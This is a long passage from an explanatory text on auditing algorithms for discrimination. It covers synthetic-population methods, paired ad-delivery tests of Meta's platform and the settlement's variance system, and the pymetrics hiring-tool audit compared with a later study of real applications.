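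The results for age in German Credit are worse than they look. The baseline's impact ratio should be close to 1.00, because age is unrelated to everything else in that population. Its error of 0.195 therefore suggests that the real ratio was about 0.2 away from parity. The six synthetic populations had similar errors, so they probably reproduced almost none of that gap. The real ratio is also imprecise, because the test data had only about 300 people, roughly 57 of them 25 or younger.

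This problem did not show up in general measures of quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the German Credit populations averaged 0.966 for matching single features and 0.926 for matching pairs, compared with 0.965 and 0.920 for the baseline.

These tests were also easier than a real audit. Both parts of each dataset described people from the same source, whereas a bank's applicants may differ from the residents counted in a census. In the COMPAS data, the shared variable was one of the system's own risk scores, which no census contains. The researchers left joining actual census data to future work.

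### When the assumption fails

Suppose a model approves everyone whose savings exceed a threshold. The population has 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the groups differ both in their occupations and in their savings within each occupation:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Office workers with enough savings | 420 (70%) | 220 (55%) | 640 (64%) |
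| Manual workers | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Manual workers with enough savings | 160 (40%) | 180 (30%) | 340 (34%) |
| Real approvals | 580 (58%) | 400 (40%) | 980 (49%) |
| Approvals in the synthetic population | 520 (52%) | 460 (46%) | 980 (49%) |

The real impact ratio is 40/58, or 0.69. The bank's data has no group labels, so it can be used only to work out that 64% of office workers and 34% of manual workers have enough savings. In the synthetic population, those rates are the same for both groups. Group A's approval rate becomes 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 34% = 52%, group B's becomes 46%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.88. The model therefore passes the four-fifths rule on the synthetic population, where the gap in approval rates is 6 points instead of 18.

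The missing 12 points come from differences in savings between people in the same occupation, so creating more synthetic people would not recover them. The estimate is too small because group B has less favorable occupations and also saves less than group A within each occupation. If group B had saved more than group A within each occupation, the estimate would have been too large or even shown the wrong group at a disadvantage.

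The synthetic population also exactly matches the bank's table of savings by occupation and the census table of occupation by group, so an auditor who checked it against them would find nothing wrong.

### What the data can establish without the assumption

Without the assumption, the same two tables allow a wide range of answers. The auditor knows that 640 of the 1,000 office workers get loans and that 600 of the 1,000 belong to group A. If all 400 office workers in group B get loans, only 240 in group A do. At the other extreme, all 600 in group A get them. In general, if an occupation has N people, of whom m get loans and n belong to group A, then:

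max(0, m + n − N) ≤ group A members with loans ≤ min(m, n)

For manual workers the range is 0 to 340. Across both occupations, the gap could be anywhere from 50 points in group B's favour to 90 points in group A's.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that two separate datasets, however large, generally cannot determine a disparity unless the variables they share perfectly predict either the protected trait or the outcomes. They then calculated the possible range of the racial gap for 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county, income or both as the shared variables. Every range included both the true gap and zero, so none could establish that a disparity existed. In their test of a medical dosing algorithm, genetic markers predicted both race and the right dose well enough for the data alone to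 establish a disparity against Asian patients. A lender is unlikely to have such an informative shared variable.

In a follow-up a month after their first paper, Ramineni and colleagues also dropped the assumption and calculated the full range of results consistent with the two datasets. They simulated 25,000 cases with three yes-or-no variables. The range always contained the true gap in approval rates, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. They also averaged all the possible values in each case to get a single estimate. The mean error was only 0.2 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled out across the simulations. The errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, so an auditor assessing one bank could still get an estimate that was far off.

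Ranges can still be useful. In a test on the Adult data, every impact ratio in the range was below 0.8, so an auditor could have reported a failure without assuming conditional independence.

### Starting from people whose race is known

Some data on both race and savings for the same people would narrow the range. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) discusses how analysts can use such data to relax the assumption. Where the law allows it, a bank could ask a sample of its applicants for their race.

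An auditor could also start with a survey that recorded race, occupation and savings for the same people, and adjust it to match the census. The usual technique is iterative proportional fitting, which *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) uses to create local populations. The program gives each survey record a weight and changes the weights until the occupation totals match the census. It then does the same for race, which disturbs the occupation totals, and repeats both steps until both sets of totals match. Every combination of the categories must appear at least once in the survey, but some combinations may be missing for small groups.

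This replaces the joining assumption with the weaker one that race and savings are related among applicants roughly as they are in the survey. But the auditor also needs accurate totals to match, and *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) calls it impractical to assume full knowledge of them. Few surveys are likely to record everything a credit model uses, such as a detailed repayment history.

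### A copula model of job candidates

An owner with all the necessary records may still have too few people in some groups. Van Els, Graus and Beauxis-Aussalet studied a prototype that recommends candidates to an international recruitment company in *Improving Fairness Assessments with Synthetic Data*. They divided data on 43,595 real candidates into 24 groups by age, gender and nationality. They wanted to know whether the system underrated some groups compared with equally suitable candidates from others, and they measured suitability by past interview success.

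To get larger samples, the researchers generated 521,074 synthetic candidates with a Gaussian copula, which models the distribution of each feature separately from the correlations between features. The program converts every feature to a bell-curve scale and measures the correlations. It then draws new sets of values with the same correlations and converts them back to the original scales.

The synthetic data preserved the correlations well, but it reproduced categories, such as types of qualification, much less accurately than numbers. The average similarity score was 0.76 for numerical features and 0.29 for categorical ones, where 1 is best. One classifier could not tell synthetic candidates from real ones, while another could for about 41% of them. The data protected privacy very poorly, scoring 0 out of 1 for gender and nationality. The researchers considered the method not yet ready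 for real use and did not report whether the recommender was biased.

They also questioned whether significance tests on synthetic candidates are valid. If a recommender selects 50 of the 100 real candidates in a group, the standard error of the selection rate is 5 points. With 10,000 synthetic candidates modelled on those 100, the usual formula gives 0.5 points, even though the auditor has learned nothing more about the group. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes research showing that analysts who treat synthetic data as real get biased results and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals.

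### Less accurate data for smaller groups

Synthetic data can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, June 2026) tested several generators on nearly 490,000 records of Black and white people from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. The records covered about ten times as many white people as Black people.

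All the generators reproduced Black people's data less accurately than white people's. The researchers compared real and synthetic tables for each pair of features and calculated the share of people who would have to change category for the tables to match. With a generator called AIM at a medium privacy setting, that share was about 2% for white men and women and 8% for Black men and women. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution, explains only part of such gaps, since they also appeared without it.

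Experiments with invented populations pointed to two other causes. A generator has less data on a small group, and it may be too simple to capture a group whose features are related in more complicated ways. When the researchers trained a separate AIM model for each group at a looser privacy setting, the error for Black men fell from 11.0% to 2.9%. At the strictest setting it fell only from 8.6% to 8.1%, because the noise has more effect on small samples.

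Andrey and colleagues did not run bias audits on their synthetic data. If a generator gives a small group the majority's patterns, an audit using that data would probably understate the gap between the groups, though other errors could exaggerate it. Developers often do not check for such errors. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) found that only two of seven representative works on generating tabular data evaluated fairness.

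A gap between groups can almost disappear in synthetic data. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Yuan and Wang (2025) propose that an auditor receive real records, create a synthetic copy with differential privacy and then delete the originals. When they tested this on the Adult data, the gap between men's and women's selection rates under one model was 19.3 points on real data and 1.1 points on synthetic data. Under another model, it fell from 17.2 points to 0.5.

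Yuan and Wang nevertheless conclude that synthetic data generally preserves fairness properties, because the average error over six measures was below 0.1 for every model. That is a weak test, because a synthetic population with no gaps at all would have had an average error of 0.092 for the first model. The generator preserved only some of the relationships between pairs of features, and they report that accuracy improved when they made it preserve the relationship between the protected trait and the true outcome. An auditor who follows their procedure starts with the real records, and could compare the gaps for several test models before deleting those records.

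## Testing Meta's advertisement delivery from outside

An outside auditor of Facebook doesn't need invented applicants, because anyone can buy an advertisement there and Facebook reports how many people saw it. Without help from Meta, which owns Facebook, researchers have used these reports to test whether Facebook steers advertisements for jobs, homes and colleges towards particular groups.

An advertiser chooses the audience and the budget, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Each time one of them opens the site, Facebook runs an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person and ranks them by total value:

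total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the person is to click, apply or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Facebook also generally sets the bids, within the advertiser's budget. An employer can therefore request an audience that is half men and half women and still reach mostly men.

### How a paired advertisement test works

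A single advertisement reveals little about the delivery system. If 60% of its viewers are men, more men may have been online that day, or rival advertisers may have outbid it for women. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues showed how much competition can matter by running identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones.

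To remove these influences, the auditor compares two advertisements:

1. Choose one audience, with roughly equal numbers from each group.
2. Create two advertisements that differ in the feature under test, such as the job or the employer.
3. Start them at the same time, with the same budget, objective and audience, and let them run for up to a day.
4. Read from Facebook's reports how many people each one reached in each group, and compare the shares.

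Both advertisements target the same users and face the same competition, so neither factor should explain a difference in who sees them. If both audiences are 60% men, the test finds no skew. If 1,500 people see each advertisement, and women make up 54% of one audience and 47% of the other, a two-sample z-test gives about 3.8, a much larger difference than chance would be likely to produce. A paired résumé test changes an applicant's apparent group, whereas this test changes the advertisement and observes which real people receive it.

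Facebook reports viewers' gender and location but not their race. Ali and colleagues worked around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's name, address and race. They divided the state's main media markets into two sets and uploaded lists of voters, which Facebook matched to its users:

| | Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington | Charlotte, Greensboro and two other markets |
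|---|---|---|
| Audience A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Audience B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

Audience A contains white users in Raleigh and Black users in Charlotte, and audience B reverses the two groups. When Facebook shows an advertisement aimed at audience A to someone in Raleigh, the auditor infers that the viewer is white. Repeating the test with audience B helps the auditor avoid mistaking local differences for racial ones. If people in Charlotte like luxury flats whatever their race, an advertisement for luxury flats will appear to favour Black users in audience A and white users in audience B.

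About 10% of deliveries went to people outside the chosen markets, and the researchers could not assign a race to them. The method also misclassifies voters who have moved from one set of markets to the other, and it covers only Black and white users.

### Lumberjacks, taxi drivers and invisible pictures

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. They ran advertisements for 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, at the same time and with the same target audience. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience up to 90% male and 72% white. For supermarket cashier jobs, the audience was up to 85% female, and for taxi driver jobs it was up to 75% Black.

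The racial figures are less certain than the gender figures. For the job advertisements, the researchers used a larger audience with no reversed version, so local interest in a type of work could account for part of the racial gap. For the housing advertisements, they used both the original and reversed audiences, and the Black share of viewers ranged from about 51% for some advertisements to over 72% for others. The evidence of skew is this difference between advertisements, not the 72% itself, because a generic advertisement that linked to Google had a similarly high share of Black viewers.

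An advertisement for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women. The picture accounted for most of the difference. To find out why, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the image data. Among all US users, invisible pictures with stereotypically male themes reached audiences that were about 58% men, compared with 44% for those with stereotypically female themes. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically.

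This is unusually direct evidence about the inside of a closed system, but the researchers could not tell how the classifier worked, which data led Facebook to associate a picture with men, or how much the classifier contributed to the skew in job advertisements. They also cautioned that other employers' advertisements for lumberjacks might reach a different audience.

### Pairing jobs that need similar qualifications

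Facebook could answer that its system had sent lumber jobs to people with relevant experience, more of whom were men. US law lets employers favour applicants who have the qualifications a job needs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tried to remove this explanation by pairing jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differed:

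| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith, a car dealer (17.9% across car dealerships) | Reeds, a jeweller (62% across jewellery shops) |

Someone who can deliver pizzas can usually deliver groceries, so a system that selected viewers only by qualifications should show both jobs to similar shares of women. The workforce figures are rough, and the one for Domino's comes from a British pay report although the vacancy was in North Carolina. But the test needed them only to predict the direction of any skew.

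The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021. On Facebook, all nine tests showed a significant skew in the predicted direction. On LinkedIn, eight showed no significant skew and one was barely significant. With nine tests at the 5% level, a fair system would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time.

The LinkedIn tests were less sensitive. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from county, as Ali and colleagues had inferred race from media market. LinkedIn also hides counties with very few viewers, which left 31% to 44% of impressions unclassified in the tests with one audience. In one of these, women accounted for 49% of the classified impressions for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. The gap was in the same direction as Facebook's, but at this sample size it would have had to exceed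 about 6.5 points to be significant. The results are stronger evidence that the platforms differ than that LinkedIn's delivery is unbiased.

Part of the skew on Facebook may have come from the advertiser's instructions. The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed, but the skew was still significant in seven of nine tests. Imana and colleagues argue that Facebook is clearly responsible for a skew that appears under this more neutral instruction.

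People with similar qualifications may not be equally interested in a job. Women might be more likely than men to click on an Instacart advertisement, and Facebook might have predicted this correctly. The test cannot distinguish an accurate prediction from a stereotype, but it does make it hard to justify the skew by differences in qualifications.

### Advertisements for colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's next audit, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), paired for-profit colleges with public ones. In the US, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. For-profit colleges have faced accusations of targeting racial minorities, and research has linked them to lower earnings and more loan defaults. The researchers chose three pairs of colleges that offered online degrees and were not very selective, such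 as Strayer University (for-profit) and Colorado State University (public).

The researchers first used neutral pictures of campuses or logos, and tested each pair of for-profit and public colleges on an audience and its reversed version. In all six tests, Facebook showed the for-profit college's advertisement to a larger share of Black users, and the difference was significant in five. The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own advertisements, with a Black face for the for-profit college and a white face for the public one. The skew grew for every pair. For Strayer and Colorado State, it rose from 7 percentage points in one neutral test to 11.

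In another set of tests, the researchers paired advertisements for public universities with advertisements for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over marketing or recruitment. Black users made up a larger share of the audience for the private university in all three pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in two. The shares were 52% for DeVry University and 44% for the public university paired with it. The advertisements used the universities' own pictures, so the result combines the effects of the institution and the picture.

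Imana and colleagues describe the results as evidence of racial discrimination by Meta's algorithm. The tests establish a racial disparity in delivery, the first step in a disparate impact claim. But they could not rule out differences in how well people knew each college, or in family ties to its former students, as the cause. Meta could also try to justify the disparity, and the tests do not show whether it would succeed.

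### The settlement and the system Meta built

The US housing department sued Facebook in March 2019, accusing it of causing housing discrimination. According to Ali and colleagues, Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a role. In a separate lawsuit, Facebook had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The paired tests made both defences harder to sustain because they held the advertiser's choices constant. At Facebook's request, Ali and colleagues relabelled their charts to show that the racial shares were estimates.

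Meta settled with the Justice Department in June 2022 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements. It launched the system in January 2023 and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit advertisements. In its technical explanation, Meta (2023) said that its policies already prohibited discriminatory advertising, but acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which demographic groups saw an advertisement. Meta also stopped offering Special Ad Audiences, a targeting tool, as part of the settlement, according to its *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

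The system compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the advertising impressions, from any advertiser, that people in the target audience received over the past 30 days. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions for the advertisement in question. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

variance = ½ Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

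If the eligible ratios are 50% men and 50% women, and the advertisement's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½(0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. Meta then raises or lowers the advertisement's bids to shift delivery towards the group that has received too few impressions. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, the surname-and-address method.

The settlement sets the share of housing advertisements that must stay within each limit over a four-month period:

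| Size of advertisement | Gender variance under 10% | Gender variance under 5% | Racial variance (estimated) under 10% | Racial variance (estimated) under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

### Checking the system

The consulting firm Guidehouse verifies Meta's compliance reports. Meta pays the firm and proposed it for the role, and the Justice Department consented. For each housing advertisement with at least 300 impressions, Meta sends Guidehouse the eligible and actual impressions by group, along with its own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse repeats the calculation and checks the totals against the targets.

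This can catch arithmetic errors, but according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Guidehouse has little means of checking the impressions themselves. It has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test advertisements and receives no information about costs. It works with aggregate results and has to trust Meta, which produced them.

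The targets count impressions, not people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also give small and large advertisements the same weight. In the researchers' example of 32,867 political advertisements, if Meta met the 81% target for race by exempting the largest 19%, almost 79% of impressions would fall outside the limit. The researchers had no evidence that Meta does this, but the settlement would allow it.

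To test the system, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labelling one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. They advertised hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Facebook might reject a housing advertisement without the label. In all 18 tests of race, the variance exceeded 10% without the system and was below 10% with it, including 15 tests where it was below 5%. In the other 18 tests, which measured gender, the variance was already below 5% in 15 without the system.

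The racial result is less conclusive than it looks because outsiders do not know Meta's eligible ratios. The researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of the advertisements that had the system switched on, and those advertisements will tend to be close to their own average. The test therefore shows that the system makes delivery more uniform, but does not confirm that Meta is aiming at the right ratios.

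Meta's system also reduced the number of people advertisements reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, the gap narrowed while both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement. Splitting the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Ordinary advertisers seldom know their audience's race, but Meta could split the budget using the estimates of race it already makes.

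The voluntary extension appeared much weaker. Black users made up 43% to 44% of the hair product advertisement's audience when it was labelled as housing, 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit offer, and 60% to 65% when it had no label. This was one advertisement tested on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied looser limits where the settlement did not bind it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, proposes asking users which economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on Facebook's judgement of relevance.

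When the parties agreed on the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, the date its letter to the judge gave for the end of the settlement's extended term. Unless the parties or the court extended the settlement again, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to the reviewer, although housing discrimination law still applies.

### A Dutch ruling on job advertisements

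The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, has ruled that Meta discriminates by gender when it shows users job advertisements. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the women's rights organisation that pursued the case, discussed the ruling in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview that the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı published in October 2026.

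Bannor pointed to tests by Global Witness, a British human rights organisation, which had paid for Facebook advertisements for real vacancies on the job site Indeed. The advertisements used gender-neutral pictures and wording, but Facebook still showed the jobs selectively by gender. Neutral advertisements make it harder for Meta to blame the advertiser's wording or pictures. Unlike the pairing of Domino's with Instacart, they do not by themselves control for qualifications, so Meta could still argue that its system was selecting people with relevant experience.

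## pymetrics: a tool that passed its audit and four million real applications

pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software, has twice let researchers see what vendors usually keep private. In 2020 it let a team from Northeastern University examine its source code, and the team concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. It later gave another team the records of more than four million real applications. That team found dozens of positions where the software recommended Black or Asian applicants far less often than the group it recommended most often.

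### How a game becomes a recommendation

People who apply to a pymetrics client play at least 12 short online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each role, the employer has at least 50 current employees play the same games. pymetrics trains a model to distinguish these employees from past players chosen at random. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 by how closely their play resembles the employees' play, and pymetrics normally recommends those who score above 0.5. The model never receives a name, race or sex.

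A model trained on a mostly white workforce might still favour the way white applicants tend to play. To prevent this, pymetrics tests each candidate model on roughly 10,000 past players who reported their race and sex, with equal numbers from each racial group. It says it releases a model only if every group's impact ratio is at least 0.8, whether the cut-off is the 50th or the 70th percentile of scores. If no model qualifies, pymetrics goes back to the employer to redefine the role or choose different employees, or abandons the project.

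### The audit by Northeastern University

Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid $104,465 for the audit, as a research grant in three instalments. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the university received all of it before the team delivered its findings. pymetrics could read the report 30 days before publication and have proprietary information removed, but it could not edit or block the findings. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start fixing the problems and have the report record those efforts. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, agreed not to work for a competitor. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published these terms and the final report, without the section on how pymetrics trains its models.

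The auditors received the source code and eight of the notebooks in which pymetrics' data scientists build models. One was a blank template. Six came from recent projects: five that pymetrics picked at random and one in which the client asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The eighth came with the full dataset for one client, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They also watched a data scientist build and release a model.

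The contract named two conditions to check: that every model ready for release had impact ratios of at least 0.8 by race and by sex, and that pymetrics did not release models that fell short. The auditors turned these into five questions, which they did not share with pymetrics in advance:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? It did, for two sexes and five racial groups.
- Do the models use race or sex as inputs? They did not. pymetrics used this information only for testing.
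- Can a client trick pymetrics into releasing a biased model? The auditors invented employee data, including sets in which white men were heavily overrepresented. Each time, the code either failed to find a model that passed or found one that did.
- Are there safeguards against human error? Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model. But pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered adequate.
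- Does missing data distort the test? Black players had more missing values, which pymetrics replaced with the median for all players. The auditors tried six other ways of filling the gaps in the test data, and the model they examined still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

The auditors were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", with many qualifications. They assumed that pymetrics had given them representative material. They examined its standard process, not the versions it customises for some clients. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not investigate whether the games predict job performance.

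The auditors also did not examine what happened once employers used the models. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a peer-reviewed account that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues wrote with four pymetrics employees, limits the audit to claims about testing before release. pymetrics said that it retested released models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The auditors called this a reasonable precaution but did not check it.

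The precaution matters because the test group consists of past players, who may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. Suppose a model passes 60% of white and 52% of Black players in the test group, a ratio of 0.87. If a bank's applicants come from different schools and occupations, the same model might pass 70% of white and 50% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.71. The auditors raised this concern. They were somewhat reassured by the variety of countries and occupations among pymetrics' past players, but could not test whether any one group of players matched a job's applicants.

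A model could also pass partly by chance, because pymetrics uses the same test group to guide its search for a fair model and to approve the result. With about 2,000 people in each racial group and pass rates near 50%, the standard error of an impact ratio is about 0.03, so a search through many models could select one whose impact ratio is slightly worse on new applicants.

### What happened to real applicants

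*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

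The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only when a group's recommendation rate failed both the four-fifths rule and a significance test.

Testing hundreds of positions produces many false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the first k results as significant. It is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among those results below 5%.

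| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.32%) | 82 (10.62%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.53% | 30.70% | 2.03% | 1.09% |
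| Recommendations lost | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

Without the correction, 136 positions rather than 82 would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining 82, since only six positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants. The two groups were about the same size, so random variation should have affected them about equally often.

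The last row of the table gives an estimate of how many more applications would have led to a recommendation if the group had matched the most-recommended group's rate at the affected positions. For Black applicants, the estimate is 11,513 out of 39,986 applications, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Since no group's rate can exceed 100%, this gap implies an average impact ratio of 0.71 or lower, so most of these applications went to positions that missed the threshold by more than a narrow margin. For Asian applicants, the average gap was 25 points. The estimates are probably a little high, because part of the leading group's lead at a given position may be due to chance.

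The affected positions received a disproportionate share of applications from Black applicants, partly because some of these positions were very large. Fewer than a quarter of them accounted for 80% of the affected applications. Disparities are also easier to detect in larger samples, so the test may have missed similar disparities in some smaller positions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, states that 26% of Black applicants applied to affected positions. That figure is the share of applications; the share of applicants is 30.70%. The summary also states that the system discriminated at these positions, which is a stronger claim than a finding of adverse impact.

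Adverse impact against Black applicants varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions, 13.9% of business and financial positions, and 3.1% of sales positions. About half of all applications were for positions with no occupation code, so this breakdown is incomplete.

Only 18 positions showed adverse impact by sex alone, 17 of them against women. But 43.84% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35.43% of applications from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. These percentages are based on comparing each group with the most-recommended combination of race and sex, which makes the test harder to pass than a comparison by race alone. The Northeastern audit had excluded combinations of race and sex by agreement.

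### How pooling hides a disparity

An invented example with two jobs shows how a tool can pass overall and fail for one employer:

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 280 of 400 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.17 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 310 of 500 (62%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 1.15 |

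At the finance employer, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.60 and z is about 3.5, so the tool fails both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. The tool appears to favour Black applicants in the pooled figures, but its high pass rate for warehouse applicants does not help Black applicants who wanted the finance job.

Pooling can hide a disparity even if Black applicants do worse in both jobs. Suppose the warehouse advances 260 of its 400 Black applicants (65%) and 140 of its 200 white applicants (70%), while the finance figures stay the same. The pooled rates are then identical, at 290 of 500 for each group, because more Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which advances a larger share of its applicants.

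Something similar may have happened in the pymetrics data. The recommendations lost at the 82 positions equal 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants, which is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points. Some of the difference arises because the benchmark was the most-recommended group, which was not always white. The rest may arise because the other positions favoured Black applicants or because Black applicants applied more often to positions with high pass rates. In an interview with Smith for *Q&A* (2026), Bana described a tool that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs as "roughly the pattern we found".

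Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines apply to each job separately, so auditors should test each one. New York City's rules let auditors pool employers' records, and the researchers acknowledge that their recommendation may contradict the city's guidance.

An audit of pymetrics for the New York law shows what a pooled result looks like to an employer. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), by the auditing firm BABL AI, which Paramount posted on its website, covers applications from 2022, the last year in the researchers' data. pymetrics ran the calculations itself, and BABL AI reviewed them and gave pymetrics an overall "PASS". The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.915. The calculations left out 200,486 applicants whose race and sex were unknown. The table of combined groups also contains 237,416 men, but the table by sex lists only 197,821. Swapping the labels for men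 and women in one of the tables would make the totals compatible.

Testing each position separately makes the results less precise. If a model recommends 58.3% of one group, an auditor needs about 280 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true impact ratio of 0.8. The 772 positions averaged at most about 200 applications from people who identified themselves as Black, so an auditor who found no significant gap at a typical position could not conclude that the position was fair.

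Averaging the gaps within positions would recover some precision and expose the tool that treats Black applicants worse in both jobs. But it would miss the disparity in the table, because the 10-point advantage in the warehouse and the 20-point disadvantage in finance nearly cancel out when the auditor weights them by sample size. Auditors therefore need to publish results for individual positions as well as an average.

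### Why the audit did not predict this

The findings of the Northeastern audit and the later study are compatible because the two examined different things. The audit established that pymetrics' code tested models against a group of past players, while the later study measured the models' effects on real applicants. The results could have differed because the applicants were unlike the test group, because models were changed for specific clients, or because some models passed by chance. Comparing each model's results on the test group and on real applicants would help separate these explanations. Neither study reports how often pymetrics withdrew a model after its own checks on real applicants.

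Bana had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, partly because it had published audits that found no measurable bias. Bana told Smith that buyers tend to take such findings "at face value".

The researchers have no causal evidence about the source of the disparities. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may have good reasons to be more cautious than someone who has always been financially comfortable. Bana also suggested that the models may have learned from workforces that were not very diverse, but the researchers could not observe who those employees were.

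### Gaps in the records

Almost 60% of applicants had no recorded race. In 2020 pymetrics had told the Northeastern auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but employers decide whether pymetrics may collect this information. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low, because they could not count affected applicants who withheld their race and had to exclude positions with too few answers. That is reasonable for the totals, but the missing applicants could raise or lower the impact ratio at an individual position.

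Many of the positions may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule can still reveal a disparity there, but a British court would not apply it as a legal standard.

The records contain pymetrics' recommendations but not employers' hiring decisions. Some employers divided recommended candidates into further tiers, and the researchers did not see how recruiters used the results. The researchers treat not being recommended as equivalent to a rejection because each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many to review by hand. That is plausible, but recruiters could still have advanced some applicants whom pymetrics did not recommend or rejected many whom it did.

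The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they could not tell from the data whether a model with adverse impact measured something the job required, or whether a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. The data end in December 2022, and tools that use language models to read résumés may behave quite differently from models that score games.

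### Rejected by every employer

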